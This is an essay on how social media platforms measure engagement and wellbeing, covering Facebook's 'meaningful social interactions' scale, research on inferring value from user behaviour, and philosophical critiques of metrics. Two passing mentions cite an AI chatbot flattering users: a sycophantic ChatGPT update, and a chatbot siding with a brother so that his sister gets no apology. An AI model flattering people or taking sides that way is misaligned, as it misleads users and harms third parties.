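Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Cunningham and colleagues report that people answer differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. On a five-point scale most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube has used a scale on which four of the five options, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", are favourable. Some platforms have tested different wordings to find questions whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees say the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other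 measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way gives a company a popular reason for demoting a post, but it can't serve as an independent check on the quality measure.

Predicted answers can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But a question about one post can't measure the harm of a long session. The man who watched clips until midnight might honestly say that each clip was worth half a minute. People may also sincerely want posts that insult their opponents, as the simulated feed based on Twitter users' answers showed.

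Other surveys cover a whole visit, the past week or life in general. Meta has regularly asked people whether they had come across bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. Companies can't tell from an answer about a whole week which posts prompted it, so they use these surveys mainly to judge launches and long-term progress.

Survey answers change most when both the question and the product change are narrow. A platform can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers and see the difference in a survey, but general wellbeing hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ranking change typically shifts such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of unfavourable comparison with others fell by 2%, but wellbeing didn't change detectably.

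Detecting small effects requires very large surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD, a company needs about 6,300 answers from each group, and for 0.01 SD it needs about 157,000. If a platform made a hundred changes in a year and each lowered wellbeing by 0.001 SD, the total loss would be 0.1 SD, which is more than people gained by leaving Facebook in the 2020 experiment. Yet no survey of a practical size would detect the effect of any single change. The company could detect the combined effect only by keeping some users on last year's version and surveying them as well.

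### Retention, quality scores and controls

Retention measures how much people keep choosing to use a product over weeks or months. Bing's sessions per user is a short-term version of it. Companies often make retention a team's goal, but they can't easily put it into a ranking formula, because whether someone still uses the product in June doesn't depend on one post in January. Engineers instead look for the weights on clicks, comments and other signals that would retain the most people. Reliable estimates require many large, long experiments, so in practice engineers can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights.

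Workshop participants generally found that responses requiring more effort, such as writing a long comment or following someone, did more for retention than quick ones. This fits YouTube's experience in 2012, when it began maximising watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose.

Retention still measures use, so it often favours the same products as shorter-term counts. People who spent months on roughly chronological feeds instead of engagement-ranked ones also came back less. The engagement-ranked feeds may have served people better or formed a stronger habit, and retention figures can't distinguish the two.

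A quality score describes the item and is the same for every reader. Google pays people to rate search results by written guidelines. LinkedIn trains a model to predict whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and Facebook has used simple rules, such as how much traffic a website attracts on its own. Engineers add the score to the formula alongside the predicted responses. Many participants had found that quality and predicted engagement are inversely related, especially for posts about politics or health.

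Quality scores complicate comparisons between engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. In the 2020 experiments, switching people to a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual feed had combined engagement predictions with quality scores, and the switch removed both.

Someone has to decide what counts as quality, and a general score can miss what a post means to a particular person. Few paid reviewers would give a blurred photograph of a newborn a high score, though the baby's relatives may value it. Platforms can rely less on reviewers by looking at who responds. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that drew responses from people with different political views tended to be more respectful and helpful than comments popular with only one side. Twitter used a similar principle to choose which user-written corrections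 to display.

Controls let people block an account, mute a word or ask to see less of something. They act directly on a person's own feed, and a platform can also learn from them. But on most platforms only a few per cent of users use any control other than the follow button. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a 2023 court case, 0.72% of people turned on a setting that hides like counts, but 35% left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default. The default affects the result so much that neither figure reliably shows how many people prefer the counts hidden.

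Rare signals can still be valuable. Negative feedback on Facebook was about 0.5% as common as positive reactions, but when the company trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts became 8% to 10% less common. Users sometimes abuse negative feedback, for instance by organising to report an opponent's posts, so some platforms limit how much each person's reports count.

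### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The change of goal that Facebook announced in January 2018 is the best-documented attempt to replace time spent with a measure closer to wellbeing. The company cited research suggesting that contact with friends is better for people than passive scrolling. Axios notes that Facebook had admitted a month earlier that too much time on the platform might be bad for people.

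Facebook staff had already turned "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, into a number in late 2017, in little more than a month. Metz describes the process in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, using documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also looked at experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts their authors went on to write. The scale therefore partly reflects what makes people post more, and posting is itself a form of engagement.

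The company had a business reason for wanting that. Hagey and Horwitz, two *Wall Street Journal* reporters, found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually leave. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) they give the main points on the scale:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without text | 5 |
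| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five words. Facebook multiplied the points for a response by 0.5 if the person responding and the poster were connected only through a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. In an invented example, a friend's wedding photograph gets 40 likes and two significant comments from friends. If friends' responses count in full, it scores 40 × 1 + 2 × 30 = 100. A post about immigration gets 20 significant comments from strangers who are insulting each other, and scores 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180.

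The people Facebook surveyed said that whom they interacted with mattered more than how. Yet the points for different types of interaction varied by a factor of 30, while the multiplier for strangers reduced a score only to about a third. A reshare with a few words added earned 30 points, even though many users said they cared little about having their posts reshared. They saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

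The much-quoted fall of 50 million hours a day in time spent on Facebook is poor evidence about the new ranking because it came before the company announced the change, as Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* explains. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform declined after the change, as Facebook had predicted, but according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook. The reports agree that the change helped the number of daily users overall, although it hurt use on Android phones in India.

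### What Facebook's own studies found

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic that year, so Peretti had a reason to blame the algorithm. But Facebook's researchers then studied links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular sites and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks.

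Political parties told Facebook the same thing. One Polish party's staff estimated that the change had shifted their posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

These documents support the claim that MSI rewarded anger, but they don't establish how much anger on Facebook increased. The parties' figures are their own estimates. Anger had also attracted readers before MSI, and Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2017 report that highly political publishers were already especially good at provoking it.

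The leaked documents also include a comparison of wellbeing that Facebook never published. In 2018 the company surveyed 100,000 people, including some it had kept on the old ranking for six months. General wellbeing did not differ between people on the old and new rankings. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 SD, a third of the gain from leaving Facebook in the 2020 experiment. In another comparison, the new ranking raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. But in surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had declined.

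The comparison makes a large direct benefit or harm unlikely. But it would have missed much of the effect that worried the researchers, because people on the old ranking could also see any angrier posts that parties wrote. Any distress those posts caused would have lowered wellbeing in both groups.

Staff proposed several corrections, including removing the boost for posts that the algorithm predicted would collect comments and reshares as they spread from person to person. In spring 2020 Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. But by then MSI, the measure that had replaced time spent, was itself a target to protect. When a team asked Mark Zuckerberg to extend the change, he was open to testing it but, according to a team leader's memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

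Facebook had already cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced internally that the reaction would soon count for zero. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. In 2021 it began removing predicted comments and shares as factors in its ranking of political posts. X made a similar correction in August 2026, when it cut the weight on replies.

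Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, told the *Journal* that people will exploit any optimisation in some ways, and that the company has a team to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that research showed certain partisan divisions "in our society" had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but Facebook's own researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula gave publishers and political parties a reason to be nastier. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since the old ranking had also counted likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested three versions before launch.

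### Treating value as hidden

Facebook's staff chose their weights through a mixture of surveys, experiments and judgement. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a way of learning from data how much each behaviour reveals. They treat value as a hidden fact about each item, which the user either values or doesn't. Clicks, replies and the rest are uncertain evidence of it, much as symptoms are of an illness. A platform can then rank items by

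P(user values the item | everything the user did with it)

The measure is the probability of value given the observed behaviour. Because the log contains no examples of value to learn from, the method needs an anchor, which is one signal whose meaning the designers are willing to assume.

Milli and colleagues applied the method to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's algorithm had sent to millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody ever presses it on a notification they value. Every press then comes from an unwanted notification, so for any group of notifications,

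share unwanted = share on which people press the button / chance that people press it on an unwanted one

In an invented example, people press the button on 2% of the notifications they open. If they press it on 4% of all unwanted notifications, half of the opened ones seem to be unwanted. But people often have to open a notification before they can judge it, so the rate may be higher for the unwanted ones they open. If that rate is 8%, only a quarter of the opened notifications are unwanted, and the other three-quarters have value.

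The researchers ran into this problem on Twitter. Their first realistic model ignored the link between opening a notification and pressing the button, so most behaviour counted as evidence that the user did not value the notification. Adding the link reversed this. The table shows how each behaviour changes the estimated probability that a user values a notification, which starts at 0.5 before any behaviour is known.

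| Behaviour | Link ignored | Link included |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opens it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watches a video in the tweet | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replies to the tweet | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Unlike a simple sum of weights, the full model can also account for combinations of behaviour. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the notification brought the user there (0.91), but weaker evidence if they were already using the app (0.64).

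These estimates depend on several assumptions besides the anchor. To work out how people treat unwanted notifications, Milli and colleagues used notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that nobody valued them. They assumed that people valued half of those the algorithm had chosen, a heuristic they say needs care. They also assumed that pressing the button means the same thing whatever else the user has done.

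The anchor is most doubtful for behaviour such as replying. Someone furious about a tweet may reply at once and never think to ask for fewer like it, so the method will count her angry reply as value. The study of X's feed that found a mismatch with users' values suggests such replies are common. Similarly, the man with the video app would have no reason to press the button until the next morning. An anchor closer to considered judgement, such as a survey answer, might do better, but far fewer people would provide one.

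Milli and colleagues mainly checked whether the results made sense, for example whether stronger responses counted for more. They did not compare the estimates with users' own answers about what they value, or track whether more people complain or leave once a platform uses the estimates, though they recommend doing both.

### Giving up a little engagement for more value

A platform may be able to increase value without measuring it, by showing people things that most of them won't like. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a site that shows two items at each visit. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average, while niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else. The user picks whichever item suits her best that day, or neither.

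Her choices follow the same kind of model that economists use for parks. If the two items have average values a and b, then

chance that she picks one = (exp(a) + exp(b)) / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

expected value of the visit = ln(1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

Suppose one user in a hundred is a fan of a niche item, which is worth 99 to them. The table compares two ways of filling the screen on a first visit.

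| Items shown | Picks an item, all users | Value to most users | Value to a fan | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 84% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| One popular, one niche | 76% | 1.4 | 99 | 2.4 |

Showing a niche item lowers engagement on the first visit, so a site that A/B tested only that visit would reject it. But about nine in ten non-fans ignore the item immediately, and the site can go back to showing them two popular ones. Fans choose the item, which identifies them to the site, and they continue to benefit on every later visit. Besbes and colleagues calculate the overall effect for sites that give more or less weight to the future, in the limiting case where fans are extremely rare.

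| Weight on each visit relative to the one before | Engagement | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit matters) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

When fans of less popular items are rare enough, showing only popular items provably maximises engagement, however much weight the site gives the future. A click counts once whether the item was worth 1 or 99 to the user, so the fans' gain has little effect on measured engagement.

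The size of the gain comes largely from how the model defines a fan. The model keeps the average value of niche items at zero, so a fan's benefit grows as fans become rarer, reaching 999 if they are one in a thousand. This tiny group gets all of the extra 53%, while everyone else loses slightly. Few things on a video site can be worth that much more to one person than to another. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with less extreme differences, in which the site started with no information about users' tastes. In some cases, though not all, they still found large gains in value with little loss of engagement.

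Users in the model also always choose what is best for them. The model therefore shows that engagement can be a poor target even without temptation or regret, but it doesn't cover what happens when a site discovers a taste that the user would rather not indulge.

### A sleep campaign that raised late-night use

Something like that may have happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, it gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 for whom the videos weren't boosted.

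In the group with the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Only 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, and the platform stopped boosting the videos for each person once one had appeared. The increases outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the algorithm learned about viewers' tastes. It scored videos by predicted responses, such as viewing time and likes, and had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them. When the campaign showed these people a celebrity telling them to go to bed, they responded, and the algorithm took their response as a sign that they liked celebrity videos. The content of the message made no difference.

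People's feeds support this account. After the campaign, games, animation and sport made up a larger share of recommendations in the group with the boost than in the other group, and news and books a smaller share. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already watched. Both groups spent about the same time on live broadcasts, which the short-video algorithm does not rank. Total use was also about the same in both groups among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign.

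Other evidence in the study is weaker. The explanation predicts the largest changes among people who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small and could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues also can't rule out that the campaign simply made people feel warmer towards the platform. An effect this large from one clip of under thirty seconds is surprising, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

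The researchers describe the later recommendations as better matched to users' preferences because people watched more of what the platform offered. Watching more is doubtful evidence of benefit for someone awake at three in the morning, and the study did not measure sleep or wellbeing. A platform could repeat the campaign while keeping responses to the reminders out of the algorithm's training data. If late-night use then fell, the reminders would have worked, and the algorithm's learning from those responses would have caused the earlier rise.

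## Measurement and judgement about what is good for people

Every measure that platforms have tried leaves something out. Several philosophers and historians think some of the loss would remain even with a better measure, because relying on a number changes people and institutions. Their opponents reply that people who decide without numbers often decide badly, and that outsiders can't check their work.

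### When a score replaces a value

In *Value Capture* (2024), C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, describes a couple, John and Shelley, who spent a European holiday with friends trying to reach the daily step goals on their fitness trackers. They turned down the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they were short of steps. Their trackers gave them no score for art or friendship, and Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more.

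He calls this value capture. It happens when:

- a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming;
- their surroundings offer an explicit version of one of these values, usually a simplified one;
- they let that version, exactly as it comes, dominate their decisions in that part of life.

Another of his examples is someone who joins Twitter to meet people and have fun, but ends up trying to increase her likes and followers. Goodhart's law is about a measure that drifts away from a goal people still hold, whereas in value capture the goal itself changes. Value capture can therefore happen even when the measure is perfectly accurate, as John and Shelley's step counts may have been.

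Someone can use a number without being captured by it. She might aim for a step count for a few months, then ask whether she feels better and drop the target if she doesn't. But capture can be hard to notice, because people may still say they value friendship while judging everything they post by its likes.

Nguyen argues that capture does harm because it stops people from adjusting their goals to suit them. People normally live with a goal for a while, notice whether it leaves them absorbed or bored, and change it accordingly. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as he could, and his trips left him happy. A Twitter user can't change what counts as a like, because the company decides that. If likes have become her goal, she no longer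 adapts her goal to her life, and the poor fit harms her even if she consented to it.

The best evidence of capture comes from American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants often compared their missions and thought about what they themselves wanted. Afterwards, most seemed to want the "best" school, as the rankings defined it. Governments reacted similarly to the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Its creators published it with a long report on how much it left out. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the report and worked to rise in the ranking, although no reward depended on it.

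Nguyen describes his own capture by rankings in *The Score* (2026), a story the podcast 99% Invisible retells. He came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the rankings, grew bored with his own writing, and nearly left the profession. He thinks metrics attract people partly because they bring the relief of a game's clarity into ordinary life, since players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes Nguyen's admission that escape is "incredibly hard" and that he has no great answer.

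These cases show that people adopt scores, but they are weaker evidence that people end up worse off. Fitness trackers seem to get people walking, and Nguyen accepts that adopting a score is sometimes worthwhile. Instagram's test of hiding like counts, which came close to removing a score, produced no detectable change in wellbeing. Such a test might miss people who adopted likes as a goal years ago, but nobody has shown that there are many of them or that they are unhappier for it.

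### Why institutions prefer numbers that travel

Value capture would do less damage if people could adjust metrics to suit themselves. To explain why they usually can't, Nguyen draws on two histories, Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998).

Porter gives the example of the hide, an old English measure defined as the amount of land needed to support a family. A hide was therefore smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. It was a fairer unit than the acre for a king rewarding his soldiers, but only local people knew how much land made a hide. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add up acres, compare them and check the result. Porter argues that large institutions prefer numbers for this reason. People who share little background can understand the information once the local detail is removed. Scott adds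 that an institution can act only on what someone has recorded in a form it can process.

In an invented example, a park warden knows that the benches by the pond fill up each morning with widowers who come to talk. She can tell her manager, who knows the pond. But the city's finance director oversees sixty parks and can't compare her remark with remarks from the other fifty-nine, so he asks each park for its number of visits. The council then sees only that the pond gets forty visits a day and doesn't learn about the widowers, even if everyone involved cares about lonely old men.

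On this account, a metric works well for an institution because it ignores circumstances, and works badly as a personal goal for the same reason. Better instruments would not change that. It doesn't follow that institutions should do without numbers, and Porter doesn't claim that they should. For example, a council that relied on wardens' stories would favour the parks whose wardens were the best storytellers.

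### Different goods on one scale

Elizabeth Anderson objects to adding up different kinds of value on a single scale in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways. They use a car park, respect a colleague, admire a painting and love a friend, and each attitude calls for different conduct. A single scale shows only how much of one thing a person would give up for another. This suits things we use, but applying it to everything means treating everything as something to use. She also thinks that market choices show what people want as private consumers, which can differ from what they would defend as citizens in a public debate.

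Suppose a council could build a café in a park by removing a small memorial garden for children who died in a fire. The café would bring visitors a surplus of £2,000 a week, far more than the garden does. A valuation study might ask the bereaved parents how much money would compensate them, and some would refuse to name a sum. Economists usually call this a protest answer and leave it out of the average. On Anderson's view, it may be the most reasonable answer. Facebook's scale for meaningful interactions raises the same problem because it gave a message of condolence the same value as thirty likes.

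An economist can reply that the council has to choose how to use its one plot of land. If it keeps the garden, it has in effect decided that the garden is worth more than £2,000 a week, and it would be more honest to say so. Anderson's defenders can answer that the council may decide by asking what it owes the parents, without committing itself to any price. That is a good answer for one garden, but it is less convincing when an agency makes hundreds of similar decisions. A council that spends £5,000 to prevent one injury at one playground but refuses to spend £500 to prevent one at another prevents fewer injuries than it could for the same money. Ranking algorithms make billions of such comparisons, too many for anyone to give reasons for each. The objection has most force for rare decisions about things that people mourn or revere.

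### Goods known only from inside

Alasdair MacIntyre objects that people cannot recognise some goods until they have pursued them. In *After Virtue* (1981) he imagines offering a child sweets to play chess, and more sweets for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time he may come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and cheating would then defeat his purpose.

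MacIntyre distinguishes two kinds of good that people can get from a practice such as chess. External goods, such as sweets, money and fame, are ones people can also get in other ways. Internal goods come only from playing chess or games like it, and only people with experience of playing can recognise them. Outsiders can therefore count the games, but must rely on players to learn whether the chess is any good. Practices also need institutions, such as clubs that provide rooms and boards. These institutions have to seek money and status, which can crowd out the internal goods.

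A SOPARC observer would record two people in a close endgame at a park chess table as two people sitting down. If the parks department funded tables according to the number of games finished, the regulars would have a reason to play fast and carelessly. The number of finished games would rise, and only the players could explain what had gone wrong.

But insiders can be wrong about their own practice. The regulars may mock beginners or make women unwelcome, and sincerely believe that this keeps standards high. A SOPARC count, which records sex and age group, would show an outsider that hardly any women or children sit at the tables. MacIntyre gives good reason to consult the players, but not to let them decide alone.

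### Causes outside the log

Even a sincere user may not be able to say why she uses an app so much. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) first asks a narrower question, whether usage logs could detect internet addiction. It takes an eight-question questionnaire, on which five positive answers indicate addiction, and works out what each answer would look like in a log. Only two would probably leave a trace: needing more and more time online to feel satisfied, and repeatedly failing to cut down. Even the second is ambiguous, because a long gap followed by heavy use could be a failed attempt to quit or a trip without a reliable connection. Staying online longer than intended leaves no clear sign, because the log doesn't record intentions. Nor does the log show lying to relatives or putting a job at risk, since these happen away from the app.

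Docherty and Biega argue more broadly that wellbeing depends on social conditions, such as income, housing and discrimination, which shape people's lives before they open an app. They compare nudging users towards healthier habits to putting a plaster on a broken leg. In an invented example, two women each spend three hours a night watching videos. One works late shifts, lives in a damp room and can't afford to go out. The other is ignoring friends who live nearby. Their logs are identical, but a time limit might help the second woman and deprive the first of a cheap comfort.

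Docherty and Biega present no new data on how much social conditions matter compared with design, and a company could use their argument as an excuse. Students at American colleges became slightly more distressed when Facebook arrived on campus, whatever their housing was like. Docherty and Biega also don't want platforms to fill the gap by collecting more data, because a platform that knew about the damp room and the late shifts would hold intimate information about millions of people. In their view, platforms should not have some of the information that matters to wellbeing.

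### How Facebook made engagement an ideal

Lewis and Christin (2024) argue in *The Politics of Engagement in Platform Governance* that Facebook's early leaders combined three ideas to make engagement an ideal, not just a stand-in for some other good. People in Silicon Valley believed that a network grows stronger as it grows larger, the advertising industry held that media should get viewers emotionally invested, and some academics regarded civic participation as the most important democratic virtue. Each idea gave the company a different reason to want more activity, so a single rising count could seem to show that it was expanding, earning money and building a community. A furious argument under a post about immigration also raises that count. The people arguing are invested and participating, but they may not be better off.

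Andrew Bosworth's June 2016 memo, "The Ugly", shows how such an ideal can lead someone to treat a moral question as settled. Bosworth granted that connecting people might result in a death by exposing someone to bullies, or help terrorists coordinate an attack. But he wrote that Facebook believed in connecting people so deeply that anything that connected more people more often was "de facto good". InsideHook's *Facebook VP Defended ‘Questionable’ Data Collection Processes in 2016* reports that he used this reasoning to defend the company's "questionable contact importing practices".

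Someone who learns that a feature may get people killed would normally ask how many, and whether a safer version would work. Bosworth's memo mentions the deaths, but no answer to those questions could change its verdict. In his view, the metrics told "the true story" about connection, so a rising count was enough to show that Facebook was doing good.

Newport, in *The Disturbing High Modernism of Silicon Valley*, sees the memo as an example of what Scott called high modernism, the belief that planners can redesign society on rational lines. The memo described the natural state of the world as fragmented by borders and languages. Newport reads this as a claim that ordinary human relationships are defective and that Facebook would supply better ones. Scott's examples include Stalin's collective farms, which caused famine. The comparison usefully identifies the confidence behind the memo, but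 it goes too far, because users can leave Facebook, even if it is hard to leave when others stay. Newport also asserts that the move online made people lonelier and more anxious, but experiments on leaving have found only small average effects on mood.

After BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, Bosworth said that he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to start a discussion. He defended the need to consider "even bad ideas, if only to eliminate them" (The Next Web, 2018). He said the memo was among the most unpopular things he had written at the company, and that the resulting debate had improved its tools. Mark Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it, adding, "We've never believed the ends justify the means." He said that connecting people wasn't enough by itself, and that the company had changed its mission in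 2017 to bringing them closer together.

If most of the staff objected, the measure had not settled the question for everyone. *Facebook Must ‘Pick Sides’ When Confronting Moral Issues, Departing Security Chief Says* (Fleishman, 2018) reports that about a week before the leak, Facebook's head of security, Alex Stamos, told colleagues in a memo of his own to pick sides on clear moral or humanitarian issues. But the company also turned Zuckerberg's better aim into a points scale, and in 2020 he wouldn't extend a correction that lowered the score too much. New Public's *Three billion people using one website… what could go wrong?* summarises the reporter Jeff Horwitz's account, in which executives repeatedly chose growth over a healthier community after employees had raised concerns. Horwitz worked largely from leaked documents, which probably over-represent disputes that the critics lost.

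### The record of human judgement

Critics of measurement have to explain what would replace it, and expert opinion is a poor substitute in many fields. At Microsoft, only a third of the ideas teams tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Kohavi and colleagues collect similar figures from elsewhere. Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009, and about 10% led to changes. Netflix reportedly considers 90% of what it tries to be wrong.

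These figures depend on the companies' own measures, so some of the failed ideas may have been good for users. Even so, the teams were trying to move a number they understood and would see within weeks. A designer who claims to know what will improve people's lives next year has a harder task and will rarely find out whether she was right.

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas did at least as well in all but one. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the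 studies, depending on the analysis, but they often matched the formulas.

Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a formula that gives every factor equal weight often beats experts, because it applies the same rule every time and they don't. His best-known example predicts how happy a marriage is from how often the couple make love minus how often they argue. This crude count of behaviour tracks part of wellbeing surprisingly well.

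But researchers can run these contests only when they agree on the outcome, such as whether a released prisoner returns to crime. If the outcome is whether an evening was good for someone, a person has to judge that before any formula can predict it. Dawes accepted that experts are needed to decide which factors belong in the formula. The couples in his example also weren't trying to raise their score, and a couple that tried to do so by never arguing might only be avoiding problems. The research therefore supports using formulas to predict an agreed outcome, but it doesn't show that the outcome is the right one to measure.

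Numbers can also expose favouritism. In 2014 New York City's parks department reviewed twenty years of its capital spending and found 215 parks that had each received less than $250,000. This can happen without any official deciding to neglect them. Influential residents ask for improvements, busy officials respond for reasons that seem sensible each time, and the pattern shows only in the totals. Porter traces much official counting to suspicion of this kind of favouritism. Officials whom outsiders distrust adopt strict rules of calculation because they can show that they followed the rules.

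Law-school rankings can be defended in a similar way. Even a crude public list is much more useful to an applicant who has never met a lawyer than to one whose parents are lawyers and can say which schools are good. Nguyen describes applicants reflecting on schools' missions but does not say how many could find out what those missions were.

### Whose choice counts

A company that replaces a count of people's choices with a view of what is good for them can also be accused of paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own benefit. Cunningham (2023) reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that people whom Meta switched to chronological feeds in 2020 spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. A manager who imposed the chronological feed because he thought it healthier would be taking away a ranked feed that many users seem to want.

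Bosworth made a version of this argument in a later internal post, which *The New York Times* published in January 2020. He compared Facebook to sugar, which is pleasant and best in moderation, and wrote that people are entitled to eat sugar and die early if they want to. He was defending people's freedom to choose, whereas his 2016 memo had defended growth as good in itself.

A company should hesitate before deciding what is good for billions of people. Docherty and Biega criticise engagement metrics, but they also warn that designers in rich Western countries may build their own idea of wellbeing into products for people who live quite differently.

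The objection that it is paternalistic to override users' choices is weaker against a change in ranking than against a ban. The company has to order posts somehow, and users never chose the engagement formula. If it stops maximising time spent, people can still scroll as much as they like. Many people also want help with limits, as American smartphone users showed when they chose to cap their own social media use. And paternalism is not at issue when the harm falls on someone else, such as a sister who never gets an apology because a chatbot took her brother's side, or a family kept awake by a festival.

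Letting users choose between feeds would answer part of the charge, but someone still has to judge which feed should be the default. Many users keep the default, as they did when Meta hid like counts. The company is in effect deciding for those users, and should at least be able to give reasons they would accept.

### Practices between measuring and judging

An organisation could collect numbers without attaching targets to them. A parks department might count visits and publish the results without using them to set budgets or bonuses. Nguyen's walker does this on a small scale when she checks her step count against how she feels. This may not be enough, since governments chased a higher ranking on the Human Development Index even though it carried no reward. Removing targets can also do harm. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010) compared England, which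 punished hospitals for missing targets on waiting times, with Scotland, which did not. Waits fell in England relative to Scotland, with little sign that other care suffered. Most people agree that shorter waits for an operation are good, but they may not agree that longer visits to an app are.

A second possibility is to require reasons for each decision. Before launching a feature, a team might have to write down why users will be better off and what evidence would show that they aren't. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on people who knew they would have to justify their judgements. Participants thought more self-critically when they learned this before forming an opinion, didn't know their audience's views, and expected questions about how they had decided, not only about the result. When they knew their audience's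 views, they tended to adopt them. A product team that writes its reasons for an executive who wants growth will therefore probably find reasons for growth. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, and there is no comparable test on product launches. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with the flattering ChatGPT update before its release, but one case can't show how often such impressions are right.

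Users or residents could also help to choose what is measured. Docherty and Biega recommend this because people know their own circumstances, but add that it can burden users with a job without asking whether they want it. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) tried something close to it in *WeBuildAI*, with an American charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations receiving the food each built a model of how they would weigh considerations such as distance and poverty, and a vote among the models then decided where deliveries should go. Participants felt that the models represented their views, and the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly. The exercise also revealed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding. These results are encouraging, but they come from one charity with a shared purpose and only a few groups to consult.

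When many people set goals together, some of the problems with numbers return. Nguyen took part in a campaign to protect the humanities at his university, and in his lightly fictionalised account the group agreed to push for 5% more posts and greater ethnic diversity. He would also have liked more creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but the group dropped these goals because it could think of no way to track them over the years. He calls this value swamping. Although the members set the goals themselves, they had to agree across many departments, which excluded anything that only some of them could recognise.

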